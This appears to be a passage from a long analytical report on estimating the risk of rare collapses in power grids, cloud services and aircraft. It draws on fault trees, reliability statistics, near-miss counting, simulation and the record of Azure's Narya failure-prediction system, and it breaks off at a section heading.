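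Outside observers can survey thousands of companies without their permission, but they often see symptoms before causes. Cloudflare's *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet* says that failing DNS was the first symptom Cloudflare noticed, but the problem had begun with a change to Facebook's internal backbone.

The most direct method is to block a service on purpose and record what stops working, including the tools engineers would use to restore it. Such a test could have exposed Facebook's problem, but disconnecting a whole backbone would be reckless, so companies have to test on a copy of the network or start with small parts of it.

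In its alert, NERC suggests testing a new data centre by changing its voltage by at least 10% in both directions. A test at exactly 10% might reveal a site that disconnects when voltage rises, as some did in July 2026. It would probably miss the counting rule from 2024, which responded to three much deeper dips in quick succession. To find such a rule, grid companies need the site's settings, which NERC also asks them to collect.

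### Two providers with one identity service

This invented example shows how the methods work together. A delivery company takes orders through provider A and switches to provider B when A fails. Each provider is down 0.1% of the time because of problems in its own systems. Both use the same identity service to check customers' logins, and neither works without it. That service is down 0.02% of the time.

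The company knows only that each provider is down about 0.12% of the time. If it assumes that they fail independently, it expects both to be down for 0.0012² of the year, or about 45 seconds. A fault tree gives a different answer. Writing A and B for the providers' own failures and I for a failure of the identity service, orders stop when

(A or I) and (B or I), which is the same as I or (A and B).

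The chance that both providers are down at any moment is about 0.0002 + 0.001² = 0.000201, which amounts to one hour and 46 minutes a year. That is 140 times the company's estimate. The second provider is still useful, since either one alone would be down for about ten and a half hours a year. In the beta-factor model, β would be about 17%, because a sixth of each provider's downtime has a shared cause.

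The problem may not show up in the company's records for years. If each failure of the identity service lasts four hours, one occurs every 2.3 years on average, and the company has a 42% chance of going two years without one.

Finding the link can take several checks. Suppose the company asks both providers for their suppliers. Provider A names the identity service, but Provider B lists only its own login product, which is the same service under another brand. The company then traces a sample of orders. Because customers stay logged in for eight hours, few orders contact the identity service, and none of those are in the sample. Next, it blocks the service for an hour in a test copy of the system. Both providers seem to pass because most customers are still logged in.

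The test works once the engineers log everyone out first. Both providers then refuse all orders, and the engineers can enter the service under the same name in both branches of the fault tree. If B moves to a separate, equally reliable identity service, the expected joint downtime falls to the original 45 seconds, provided the two services don't share another dependency.

### Measuring concentration

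The number of customers that depend on a supplier limits how far one of its defects can spread. For AI models, this dependence is easier to describe in general terms than to measure. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) say in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that a few frontier models and datasets dominate the field, but they cite earlier work for this rather than measuring it.

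Even exact market shares could understate shared dependencies, because products with different names can run on the same model. Suppose five companies each sell an AI operations tool to a fifth of the market. The chance that two randomly chosen customers use the same tool is 5 × 0.2² = 20%. If four of the tools run on one model and the fifth on another, the chance that the two customers depend on the same model is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. Economists call this sum of squared shares the Herfindahl index. To use it to assess reliability, an analyst would have to calculate it separately for tools, models and the clouds that run the models, and find out which customers could switch in an emergency.

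Data-centre demand is easier to measure. The Vanguard USA cites a PJM forecast that its peak demand will grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and that data centres will account for 30 of those gigawatts. The amount of demand that one fault can disconnect is likely to grow as well, unless newer sites tolerate voltage dips better.

### Objections to mapping

A complete map of shared dependencies would help an attacker choose a target. Regulators can reduce this risk by limiting who sees the map. For example, PJM planned to share its register of sites that use 50 megawatts or more with states, utilities and regulators under confidentiality rules. The register was due to start on 12 October 2026, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. But secrecy also keeps companies from learning which dependencies they share. Cryptographic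 methods let two companies compare lists and learn only the entries that match. These methods would have failed in the delivery company's case because the same service appeared under two names.

Maps also go out of date. If, for illustration, 2% of a company's dependencies change each month, about 22% of an annual map is wrong by the time the next one is made. The company can update the map automatically from traces and software inventories, and use slower methods only for the few services whose loss would stop everything. Under NERC's alert, a change in a data centre's settings is similarly a reason for a new study.

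A more basic objection is that concentration can make services more reliable on average. A large supplier can afford specialists and backups that a small customer can't. Suppose 100 hospitals run their own record systems, each down for 20 hours a year at unrelated times, and then all move to one supplier that is down for five hours a year. Total downtime falls from 2,000 hospital-hours to 500. But before the move, a hospital whose system was down could almost always send patients to one whose system was working. It can't do that when the supplier is down, because all 100 hospitals lose their records at once. The hospitals could get most of the benefits of both arrangements by using the supplier and keeping a simple, separate copy of their essential records.

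Spreading customers among many suppliers also does not guarantee that failures will be independent. The Virginia data centres used equipment from various vendors, but most of the lost demand still left the grid at the same voltage dip.

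## How can collapse risk be estimated when small failures no longer appear in the record?

The delivery company in the last section had a 42% chance of going two years without a joint failure, so two quiet years would have been weak evidence about its risk. If collapses happen at random at a constant rate of λ a year, the chance of getting through n years without one is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after n quiet years is roughly 3/n a year.

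Ten years without a collapse are therefore compatible with a rate of 0.3 a year, or about one collapse every three years. It would take about 300 years without a collapse to support a claim of less than one a century. The true rate may be far below the upper bound, but the record isn't enough to establish that.

Great Britain has never lost power nationwide, and the UK Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)*, an entry in the national risk register, calls the likelihood low. Even 90 years without a nationwide failure would only rule out rates above about one failure every 30 years. Claiming a lower rate requires other evidence, such as how engineers design and run the grid.

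### The limits of testing

Software engineers have the same problem when a program must almost never fail. A common requirement for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much testing would justify such a claim. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should put the chance of its running for another t hours at

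t₀/(t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To conclude that it has an even chance of running another billion hours without failure, an observer must first watch it run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because engineers find and remove the frequent faults first, leaving the rarer ones. In one military-style command and control program, engineers had to test for 22 times the average time between failures by the time that average reached 289 units of running time, and for 70 times the average by the time it reached 1,054. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

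An observer who starts with a strong belief that the program is reliable can reach a stronger conclusion, but that belief needs evidence too. A good record with earlier programs is weak evidence, because nobody can measure how similar two programs are. Littlewood and Strigini advised against designs that need extreme reliability from software. They cite British nuclear guidelines of the time, under which engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate such reliability.

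### Why pooling often fails

A company with 30 sites could try to collect 300 quiet years in a decade by adding up the years from every site. This works for causes that strike each site separately. But a defect that would bring down all 30 sites together has had only ten years to appear, so the upper bound on its rate is still 0.3 a year.

Pooling data from several years has a similar flaw if the system changes. *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation* (Dobson, Carreras and Newman, 2004) describes evidence from models that the risk of cascading blackouts rises sharply once a grid's load passes a critical level. If a grid spent nine years well below that level and one year above it, only the last year is direct evidence of its present risk. New software also makes older data less relevant. A company that retrains its control model every month may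 have only a month of experience with the current version.

Collapses happen too rarely for us to estimate their risk by waiting and counting them. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2013), in *How Many Occurrences of Rare Blackout Events Are Needed*, calculate that it takes 11 occurrences to estimate a rare event's probability within a factor of two with 95% confidence. For a blackout that happens once in 50 years, that means about 550 years of data.

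### Extrapolating from small losses to large ones

Because large events are rare, analysts usually estimate their risk from smaller ones. Extreme value methods fit a curve to the sizes of all losses above some threshold and extend it to sizes that nobody has seen. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, reviews attempts to do this for solar storms, which can damage power grids. The most influential estimate put the chance of another storm as strong as the Carrington event of 1859 at 12% per decade.

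Blackouts look suited to this method because their sizes often follow a power law, in which the number of events falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size. An analysis of Scottish fault data for NESO, Britain's energy system operator, found this pattern. *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk* (Carreras, Newman and Dobson, 2016) found it among large blackouts in western North America, where large blackouts posed a greater risk than medium-sized ones. But automation removes many medium-sized outages from the record, which does not happen with medium-sized solar storms.

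An illustrative example shows what that does to an estimate. Suppose that, if nothing intervened, a grid would have 1,000 losses of at least 10 megawatts a century, 100 of at least 100, ten of at least 1,000, and one of at least 10,000, which counts as a collapse. An analyst fits the power law

losses of at least s megawatts = N × (10/s)^a,

where N is the number of recorded losses and the best estimate of a is 1 divided by the average of ln(s/10). The table gives the results for a record so long that chance plays no part.

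| What automation prevents | Losses recorded per century | Fitted a | Estimated collapses per century | Actual collapses per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% of losses from 10 to 100 megawatts | 190 | 0.48 | 7 | 1 |
| 90% of losses from 100 to 10,000 megawatts | 911 | 1.28 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 90% of losses of every size | 100 | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In the third row, the analyst expects a collapse about once in 780 years, but the true rate is once a century. In the second row, the analyst overestimates the risk because the software removed the small losses and made large ones look typical. Automation doesn't distort the estimate if it works equally well on losses of every size, as in the last row, where it also makes the grid ten times safer.

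The case in the last row is probably rare. The software has enough spare capacity to correct almost everything on a calm day, but it may run out on a stressed day, when the largest losses also occur. Whether a loss reaches the record therefore depends on the same stress that determines its size.

Analysts can sometimes avoid the problem by raising the threshold. In the second row, a threshold of 100 megawatts gives the right answer because the software doesn't affect losses above that size. In the third row, the threshold would have to be 10,000 megawatts, which leaves one event a century. The grid company would do better to log each loss that its software prevented, with an estimate of its size.

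### Counting near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long used near misses to estimate the risk of a rare accident. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* describes the method. Nuclear plants must report certain faults, and NRC staff run all but the clearly minor ones through a risk model of the plant built on event trees. An event tree starts from a fault and branches at each safeguard, which can work or fail. Multiplying the probabilities along a path that ends in reactor core damage gives the chance of reaching that end.

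When a nuclear plant loses its outside power supply, NRC staff calculate the chance that this would have led to core damage. When a backup was broken but not needed, they calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant's risk of core damage is normally 1 in 100,000 a year, but 3 in 100,000 when one of its diesel generators is broken. If the generator is broken for 94 days, the added risk is about 5 in a million. The NRC counts a broken backup as a precursor if it adds a risk of at least one in a million, and calls a result of one in a thousand or more "significant".

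Nuclear plants issued 165 reports in 2024, nine of which described precursors, according to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025). A tenth precursor, the failure of a diesel generator during a 24-hour test at the Waterford plant, had no such report. Eight of the ten were equipment faults rather than emergencies in progress, so a list of accidents would have omitted them, even though each lasted three months or more by the NRC's figures.

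The 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024 are the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. But two of them, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total estimated risk, so the number of precursors can fall while the risk rises. Hunter sees the lack of a significant upward trend as a sign that plants manage their risk effectively. That may be right, but a trend would be hard to detect in ten years of data when two events account for most of the risk.

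A cloud company could apply the method to its software's repairs. Suppose (illustrative) that it logs 400 automatic failovers a year and finds that 40 of them left almost no spare capacity. If there is a 1% chance of a second failure before the capacity returns, and operators fail to cope with 20% of those, the service collapses

40 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.08 times a year,

or about once in 12 years. The last factor is the failure rate from the handover calculation. If the company knows only that the chance of a second failure is between 0.2% and 5%, and that operators fail between 5% and 50% of the time, the result could be anything from 0.004 to 1 collapse a year.

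An event tree also omits anything its designers did not imagine. A tree for AWS's database would have covered the October 2025 failure only if it had included a branch in which one Enactor deleted the plan that another had just applied.

### Assuming the worst about what nobody knows

Littlewood and Strigini's calculation depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and people can rarely state such beliefs in full. Conservative Bayesian methods require only a partial statement. They then use the complete set of beliefs that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic estimate.

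Suppose a company is 90% confident that its service collapses no more than once in 1,000 years, and has no opinion about the remaining 10%. It wants to claim less than one collapse a century. In the worst case, the 90% sits at exactly once in 1,000 years and the 10% at just over once a century, because a quiet record does least to tell those two apart. After n quiet years, the company's confidence in its claim is then

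0.9e^(−0.001n) / (0.9e^(−0.001n) + 0.1e^(−0.01n)).

Ten quiet years raise confidence from 90% to 91%, and a hundred raise it to 96%. Almost all of that confidence comes from the initial judgement, which the company would have to justify some other way.

These calculations usually treat each year or test as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) warn in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that this can make an assessment extremely optimistic, since software that fails too often may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), they also find cases where a perfect record justifies less confidence than a record with a few failures. This is possible because a perfect record may mean that every test repeated the same easy conditions,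 while a few failures suggest that the tests were varied enough to find problems.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends conservative methods to predict the worst-case chance that software will run without failure. The main weakness of these methods is that they give a cautious assessor with little initial evidence an answer too pessimistic to act on.

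### Simulating rare collapses

A computer model of a grid can simulate far more years than anyone can observe, but in plain simulation most of those years contain no large failure. In *Towards High-Efficiency Cascading Outage Simulation and Analysis in Power Systems*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2016) simulated cascades on a standard test grid with 24,000 megawatts of demand. None of their 50,000 plain runs cut off more than 1,000 megawatts.

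Guo and colleagues then used importance sampling, which makes failures more common in the simulation and corrects for it afterwards. For example, they made each component 1.5 times as likely to fail at each step. A cascade of ten failures then occurs about 1.5¹⁰, or 58, times as often, so each one counts as 1/58 of a run. In 2,000 runs, they found cascades with losses of up to 1,400 megawatts, with a probability of nearly one in 100 million. When they doubled the failure rates instead, they found losses of over 2,000 megawatts, but their estimates for small losses became less accurate.

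A related method, splitting, divides the path to a collapse into stages. If a blackout takes four stages and 1% of runs complete each one, plain simulation needs about 100 million runs to produce one blackout. With splitting, about ten of the first 1,000 runs complete the first stage, and the program starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those ten. After four such rounds, 4,000 runs have produced about ten blackouts. The analyst has to choose the stages well, however, and a stage that few runs complete will still need many runs.

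Both methods estimate the probability of a collapse in the model, which may be very different from the probability on the real grid. Guo and colleagues estimate the probability of losses above 2,000 megawatts at nearly 10⁻¹⁶, but their simplified grid model is far more likely than that to leave out something important. For example, a simulation that doesn't model software defects will never produce a collapse caused by one.

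*The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes* (2017) adds that such simulations give little physical insight into how a severe blackout develops. Some newer methods search instead for the most probable route to a collapse, called an instanton. According to *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026), the instanton shows both the mechanism and how quickly the probability falls as the event gets larger. Engineers could then strengthen the grid along that route even if they distrusted the estimated probability.

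### Switching the automation off

A company can directly measure how many faults its software masks by switching that software off. Suppose a cloud company disables automatic failover for a random tenth of its services for a week, and those services have 12 interruptions while an equally large group that keeps failover on has one. Failover was then masking roughly 11 of every 12 faults, and analysts can use those masked faults to correct the record of small losses.

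The test covers only the faults that happen to occur that week and provides little evidence about a defect that would stop every service at once. Companies can't run it where a single failure would be dangerous, so a grid operator would have to use a simulator.

Engineers can also overload a system on purpose. This works for a bridge, which will almost certainly hold its normal load if it holds twice that much. Software fails under particular combinations of events that heavy load may not produce, so Littlewood and Strigini consider stress testing a good way to find software faults but a poor way to measure reliability. Repeating a known test gives even weaker evidence because, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) suggests, developers may have tuned their system to pass it.

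### Asking experts

When there are too few data and no adequate model, analysts can ask people who know the system to estimate the risk. Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020) did this in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement* for the chance that a whole power system would shut down. They believed nobody had tried this approach for a power grid before.

The researchers expected that experts would struggle to judge the chance of a total shutdown directly, so they broke the problem into steps with an event tree. The tree starts from conditions that operators can observe, such as low voltage or an overloaded line, then branches on whether the operator corrects them. At a day-and-a-half workshop, 11 experts each gave a best estimate and a range for every step. They then saw the group's estimates without names, discussed them openly, and could revise their own. The researchers also asked the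 experts questions about past incidents to which they already knew the answers, and gave more weight to experts who had judged their own uncertainty well.

The overall estimate is confidential. On some questions the experts still disagreed after the discussion, and two widened their ranges. Bell and colleagues think the most important judgement may have been whether operators would manage to relieve a stressed system. Few experts can have seen operators attempt this often, and if automation now handles most minor cases, future experts will have seen it less. The participants noted that staff lacked experience of emergencies.

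According to a report for the grid operator, Britain had no quantitative method for assessing extreme events across its whole energy system as of 2024, and existing government assessments were qualitative (NESO, 2024).

### What to log, and how much uncertainty is left

All of these methods need data that a company loses if its software repairs faults without recording the details. For each repair, the log should record what failed, which version of the software acted, how large a loss it prevented, and how much spare capacity remained while the failed part was out of service. It should also record how many hours the system spent at each level of load, including hours when nothing failed. Without those hours, an analyst can count faults under heavy load but can't calculate how likely they are.

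Such a log narrows the estimate for the cloud company. Over ten years it would contain 400 failovers that left almost no spare capacity. If a second failure followed in four of them, the chance of a second failure per failover is between about 0.3% and 2.6%, with 95% confidence. If operators have also passed 14 realistic drills in a row, their failure rate is probably below 20%. With 5% kept as the lowest plausible failure rate for operators, the company can expect a collapse between once every 5 years and once every 180 years.

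That range covers only the paths in the event tree. For a shared defect that nobody has thought of, the company's only evidence is its ten quiet years, which are consistent with a rate of up to 0.3 a year, and that limit assumes the system hasn't changed. The company can be more certain about whether its risk is rising or falling. If failovers with almost no spare capacity rise from 40 a year to 80 while the other two rates stay the same, the expected number of collapses along that path doubles, whatever it was to begin with.

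## Do AI monitoring and predictive maintenance make systems less fragile?

The cloud company's estimate in the last section depended on a detailed log of every repair, which only software can keep for a large fleet of machines. Supporters of automation argue that it also finds faults people miss and acts before they spread, so fewer small failures become large ones.

In *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions*, Microsoft's Levy, Yao and colleagues (2020) make the case for Narya, software that predicts which Azure servers will fail and chooses a response. They describe a server that had a predicted 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the server crashed 31 hours later. A later diagnosis pointed to a faulty disk. The crash took 17 virtual machines offline, including one that Azure had placed there after the warning, and Azure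 needed 74 minutes to recreate them elsewhere. If Azure had acted on the warning, it could probably have moved most of them while they were still running.

Narya's predictors process tens of terabytes of health data a day, far more than any operator could read. Its experiments also correct engineers' mistakes. Engineers expected a quick restart of the host's operating system to help after a certain disk error, but it failed on all 51 servers where Narya tried it.

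*Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) lists predictive maintenance of physical equipment as an opportunity for AI in infrastructure, but warns that researchers have tried many proposed uses only in laboratories or other limited settings. Monitoring and predictive maintenance have longer field records on power lines, cloud servers and airliners.

### How predictive maintenance works

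A company can repair equipment after it breaks, on a fixed schedule, or when measurements suggest it will soon break. The third approach, predictive maintenance, needs a history of sensor readings, an estimate of the equipment's remaining life, and a threshold at which to repair.

In an illustrative case, a turbine bearing vibrates at 2 millimetres a second when new and at 4 after ten weeks, and it fails at 8. If vibration rises in a straight line, the bearing has 20 weeks left. If vibration doubles every ten weeks, it has only ten. A company that needs six weeks to get and fit a replacement should plan for the faster rise and order the part when vibration reaches about 5.3 millimetres a second. The company risks a breakdown if it sets this threshold higher and wastes some of the bearing's useful life if it sets it lower.

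Narya's learned model estimates the chance that a server will fail soon. Engineers train it on past failures, labelling signals from the seven days before each one as signs of failure and earlier signals as normal. They chose seven days because they found no significant difference between failing and healthy servers in earlier signals.

Levy and colleagues note that a failure is predictable only if it develops gradually and leaves measurable signs. Disk wear and memory leaks often fit this description, but the timing fault that emptied AWS's address records in 2025 and the missing value that crashed CrowdStrike customers' computers did not. Predictive maintenance can therefore prevent many ordinary failures but barely reduce the risk from such defects.

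### False alarms and missed faults

Lowering the alarm threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. For cloud servers, *Exploring Error Bits for Memory Failure Prediction* (2023) and *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) use the same formula to find out when prediction does more harm than good. After an alarm, the company moves the virtual machines to another server. Most can move while running, but a fraction y have to stop first, which interrupts their users. If every server holds the same number of virtual machines, then

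reduction in interruptions = recall × (1 − y/precision),

where recall is the share of faults that the model predicts and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Prediction causes more interruptions than it prevents if precision falls below y. The 2023 paper sets y at 0.1, based on observations of a production system.

The table applies this value to 100 failing servers (illustrative). Interruptions are in servers' worth of virtual machines.

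| Alarm threshold | Alarms | Faults predicted | Faults missed | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| High | 50 | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Medium | 160 | 80 | 20 | 36 |
| Low | 1,000 | 95 | 5 | 105 |

The low threshold catches nearly every fault but leaves customers worse off than no prediction would. It also empties 905 healthy servers, which the formula leaves out. If the company keeps those servers out of use until it has checked them, the low threshold also reduces spare capacity.

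The best threshold for acting on a warning is lower when a missed fault costs much more than a false alarm. If replacing a transformer early costs €20,000 and an unexpected failure costs €1 million, replacement saves money on average once the chance of failure exceeds 2%, even though up to 49 in 50 replacements may be unnecessary.

### Rerouting power around a fault

Automatic fault isolation on power lines limits how many customers each fault affects, though it doesn't predict faults. When a tree falls on a line, sensors locate the fault and switches open on both sides of it. Another switch then connects the healthy section beyond the fault to a neighbouring line. This usually takes less than a minute, but it can take five minutes or more if an operator has to approve the switching.

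The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 such operations at five utilities over one year. Fault isolation reduced the number of customers interrupted by 45% and the total minutes of interruption by 51%. These percentages compare actual outcomes with estimates of what would have happened without the equipment, and there was no comparison group of similar lines. The department's totals are also inconsistent. The detailed data add up to about 208,000 fewer customers interrupted and 18 million fewer minutes of interruption, while the summary gives 270,000 and 38 million.

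Fully automatic schemes reduced the number of customers interrupted by 55%, compared with 35% for schemes that needed approval. Part of this gap arises because the industry counts only interruptions of at least five minutes as sustained, so a customer reconnected after one minute is left out of the count. The gap was much smaller for total minutes of interruption, which fell by 53% with fully automatic schemes and 47% with those that needed approval.

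EPRI's *Distribution Grid Resiliency* (2015), based largely on surveys and discussions with utilities, concludes that automatic restoration helps in minor and major storms but brings no additional benefit once damage becomes catastrophic. One reason is that neighbouring lines may also be damaged or may lack the capacity to supply more customers. Suppose two lines each run at 60% of capacity. If a fault cuts off half of one line's customers, the other line can supply them and run at 90%. If both lines had been running at 75%, the other line would have to run at about 113%, so those customers would stay without power.

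Some utilities also turn the automation off in major storms, partly to protect repair crews who don't know the system. Their operators then have to do the switching by hand when they are busiest. But according to a separate U.S. Department of Energy report on three projects, smart-grid technology sped up restoration after major storms.

Fault isolation can make reliability statistics look worse. In an example from EPRI, customers lose 9,600 hours of power over four outages without automation and 7,200 hours with it. But the average interruption gets longer, from 2 hours to 2.4, because automation removes mostly short interruptions from the calculation.

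Rules that exclude large storms from the statistics can have a similar effect. Suppose a utility with a million customers may leave out any storm that interrupts at least 10% of them. A storm that would have interrupted 110,000 customers is left out, but if automation reduces the number to 90,000, all 90,000 interruptions count. EPRI found that automation had moved storms back into the official record this way at two or more utilities.

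### Fewer interruptions at Azure

Narya's results come from a stronger design. When the software flags a server, it randomly assigns it one of several responses, then counts interruptions to the server's virtual machines, including those it moved elsewhere. Azure used to treat all flagged servers the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on them, moved the existing ones if it could, waited seven days, forced the rest to move, and sent the server for repair.

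Levy and colleagues estimate that Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware failures it targets by 26% compared with the old policy, based on nine experiments running in March 2020. Always choosing the best response would have reduced these interruptions by 35%. Narya's alarms were correct 79% of the time, but it predicted only 51% of failures. Early warning helped Azure move more virtual machines off servers predicted to fail, an average of 5.6 per server compared with three when there was little lead time.

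Azure replaced Narya with a broader system in 2024. In *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime*, Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues claim that it cut reboots by a further 36% or more. This is weaker evidence than the 2020 experiments, because it is the company's own figure and they don't explain how they measured it.

Neither figure shows whether the software prevents outages that disable many servers at once. Levy and colleagues chose to count interruptions rather than total downtime partly because long incidents were "now rare in Azure". By this measure, a virtual machine down for a minute counts the same as one down for a day. Counting interruptions suits customers who are annoyed by frequent ones, but it does not lead Narya to favor responses that prevent rare, long outages.

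### Fatal accidents in newer aircraft

Aviation statistics include large failures. Airbus divides jet airliners into four generations. In the fourth, which began with the A320 in 1988, computers interpret the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude, which is called flight envelope protection.

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2025* (2026) gives a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights for fourth-generation aircraft, about 70% lower than the 0.12 to 0.14 for the third generation. Airbus counts accidents that cause only serious injuries as fatal. Airbus' *Accident Rates* puts the rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight 91% lower for the fourth generation than for the third, and records none for the fourth generation in the past decade. Envelope protection is meant to prevent this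 type of accident, so one would expect the larger reduction if it works, although the two comparisons may cover different periods.

This is the best evidence in favour of automation, because accident rates include its side effects. The 747 pilots described earlier had lost much of their skill at navigating without a flight computer. If such losses had outweighed the benefits, the newest aircraft should have more fatal accidents, not fewer. So the pilots' failure rate in the handover calculation can't have risen enough to cancel the gains.

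However, the comparison is observational. Newer aircraft also have newer engines and structures, and different airlines may fly them on different routes. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the result. It left out the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified the cause. Counting that crash would not close the gap between the generations.

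Aircraft also fail mostly one at a time. An engine failure on one aircraft adds no load to the others, whereas when a server or power line fails, others take on its load. A low accident rate in aviation is therefore weak evidence about failures that spread through a connected system.

### Results with the tool switched off

Three questions help distinguish a safer system from one that only has fewer interruptions: whether the results include large events, how much spare capacity is left afterwards, and what happens when the tool is off.

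| Deployment | Large events | Spare capacity afterwards | Results without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid fault isolation | EPRI expects no added benefit in catastrophic storms | Not reported | Estimated for each outage |
| Narya | Not measured separately | Protected by a cap, but not part of the score | Measured on individual servers in some experiments |
| Fourth-generation jets | Fatal accidents counted | Not comparable | Not measured |

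Levy and colleagues acknowledge that capacity "cannot be easily added into the cost" that Narya is designed to minimise. Instead, Azure caps how many servers each rule can close to new work in one cluster at a time. Such a cap might have limited the earlier Azure storage failure, in which repair software kept removing servers that the system needed.

Some of Narya's experiments include doing nothing as an option, which measures what happens to a single server without the tool. They don't test how well Azure would run if Narya stopped working everywhere at once, after engineers had come to rely on it.

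### Repairs that erase the evidence

Preventive repairs also leave the next version of the model with fewer examples to learn from. If a company replaces a disk because the model predicts it will fail, nobody finds out whether it would have.

Suppose that 100 servers a month develop failing disks (illustrative). In 80 of them, read errors rise first, and the model learns to flag this pattern. The company repairs all 80 in time, so the next month's record contains 20 failures, none of which followed a rise in read errors. Engineers could retrain the model in three ways:

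- If they label the repaired servers as healthy, the model learns that read errors are harmless, and the failures return.
- If they label them as failed, every false alarm counts as a correct prediction, and the model may flag more and more healthy servers.
- If they leave them out, the model depends on old examples that may not apply to newer hardware.

Operators can check a failure prediction by examining the equipment they removed. Azure counts a prediction as correct if the server fails from the suspected fault, or if a diagnosis confirms that fault after Narya, its failure-prevention system, has acted.

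A company can also check its alarms by leaving some flagged servers alone. If it does nothing about 20 of 400 flagged servers, chosen at random, and 16 of them fail, it can estimate that between 56% and 94% of its alarms are correct. It might have prevented those 16 failures. A cloud company can accept that, but a utility can't let transformers fail just to get better data.

Levy and colleagues found that Narya did best when it kept trying alternatives to the apparent best response in 5–10% of cases. *Deoxys* (2024), which presents a rival method, objects that experiments on live services can make them worse, and recommends learning from past records instead. But such records can show which response works best only if engineers have tried different responses on similar servers.

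Rare faults are hard to learn from. Narya gives observations less weight as they age, and after three months they count for almost nothing. This helps it adapt to new hardware, but what it learns from a fault that appears once a year will have almost no weight by the time the fault returns.

### When monitoring exposes or hides weakness

Monitoring exposes weakness if the software reports the faults it corrects, if those reports lead to physical repairs, and if the monitor can keep working when the system it watches fails. It tends to hide weakness if it corrects faults silently, returns suspect equipment to service before anyone examines it, or relies on the same power, network or data as that equipment. Even a monitor that meets these conditions won't expose a gray failure it can't detect.

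Grid fault isolation helps ensure that damage is reported and repaired. The switches restore power only to healthy sections of a line, so the damaged section stays dark until a crew repairs it, and the software shows the crew where to look. Brief faults are easier to overlook. A branch that touches a line in the wind may cause several short interruptions before it brings the line down. Sustained-outage statistics leave these out, so utilities need to count them too.

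The switches must work when the grid around them has failed, so their weak point is the batteries and communications network they depend on. The U.S. Department of Energy found that the network has to be more resilient than the grid, and at one utility, radio coverage was too poor in several places for the switches to work. EPRI reports that some utilities size batteries to last 48 hours, while others accept one or two hours. In a long outage, some batteries drain so far that they can't be recharged. A utility could track this risk by recording how often a switch fails to respond during an outage, and by testing batteries at the temperatures they reach in summer. According to EPRI, every 8°C rise halves the life of a sealed lead-acid battery.

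Azure has a mixed record of getting suspect servers repaired. Its newer system warns customers that their server may be degraded, moves their work, and sends the server to technicians with a description of the suspected fault. For one storage-related error, the older system, Narya, tested returning servers to service after a waiting period instead of sending them for diagnosis. This halved the interruptions from that type of error, so many of the servers were probably fine. But Narya tracks the results of each response for only 10 to 30 days, so a fault that came back after three months would not have counted against the decision. Azure could check for such faults by comparing the later failure rates of returned servers with those of similar servers that technicians had examined.

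Narya also worked around a driver fault by predicting the failures it caused. When a firmware update fixed the fault in mid-2020, the savings credited to Narya fell, even though Azure had become more reliable. Rewarding the team for those savings would have discouraged the fix.

Narya is only partly independent of what it monitors, because its data come from software on the same servers. The teams running Narya once missed a change in the format of several important signals until a separate monitor caught it. Outdated rules have also flagged many servers within a short time. Azure responded by limiting how fast Narya can act and adding a separate check for unusual numbers of alarms, which can stop a faulty rule before it takes too many servers out of use.

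## Which warning signs can be seen before a collapse?

Azure's engineers could not tell failing servers from healthy ones until about a week before the failure. Other weaknesses show signs months or years ahead, or show none, depending mainly on whether they grow.

Spare capacity shrinks gradually, and a company can measure it every month. Operators also lose practice gradually, and drills can track the loss. A latent defect can cause a collapse without growing first. The missing value in CrowdStrike's software had no visible effect for five months, and then it crashed millions of computers at once. Facebook's engineers got no signal that their repair tools depended on the backbone network until the backbone failed. Such defects produce no trend to watch, so someone has to look for the fault itself.

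A self-sustaining overload leaves little time to act once it starts, because retries multiply within seconds, but engineers can calculate the danger beforehand. In the earlier retry model with one retry per request, any load above 50 requests a second is a warning sign, even when every request succeeds.

### Counting the corrections

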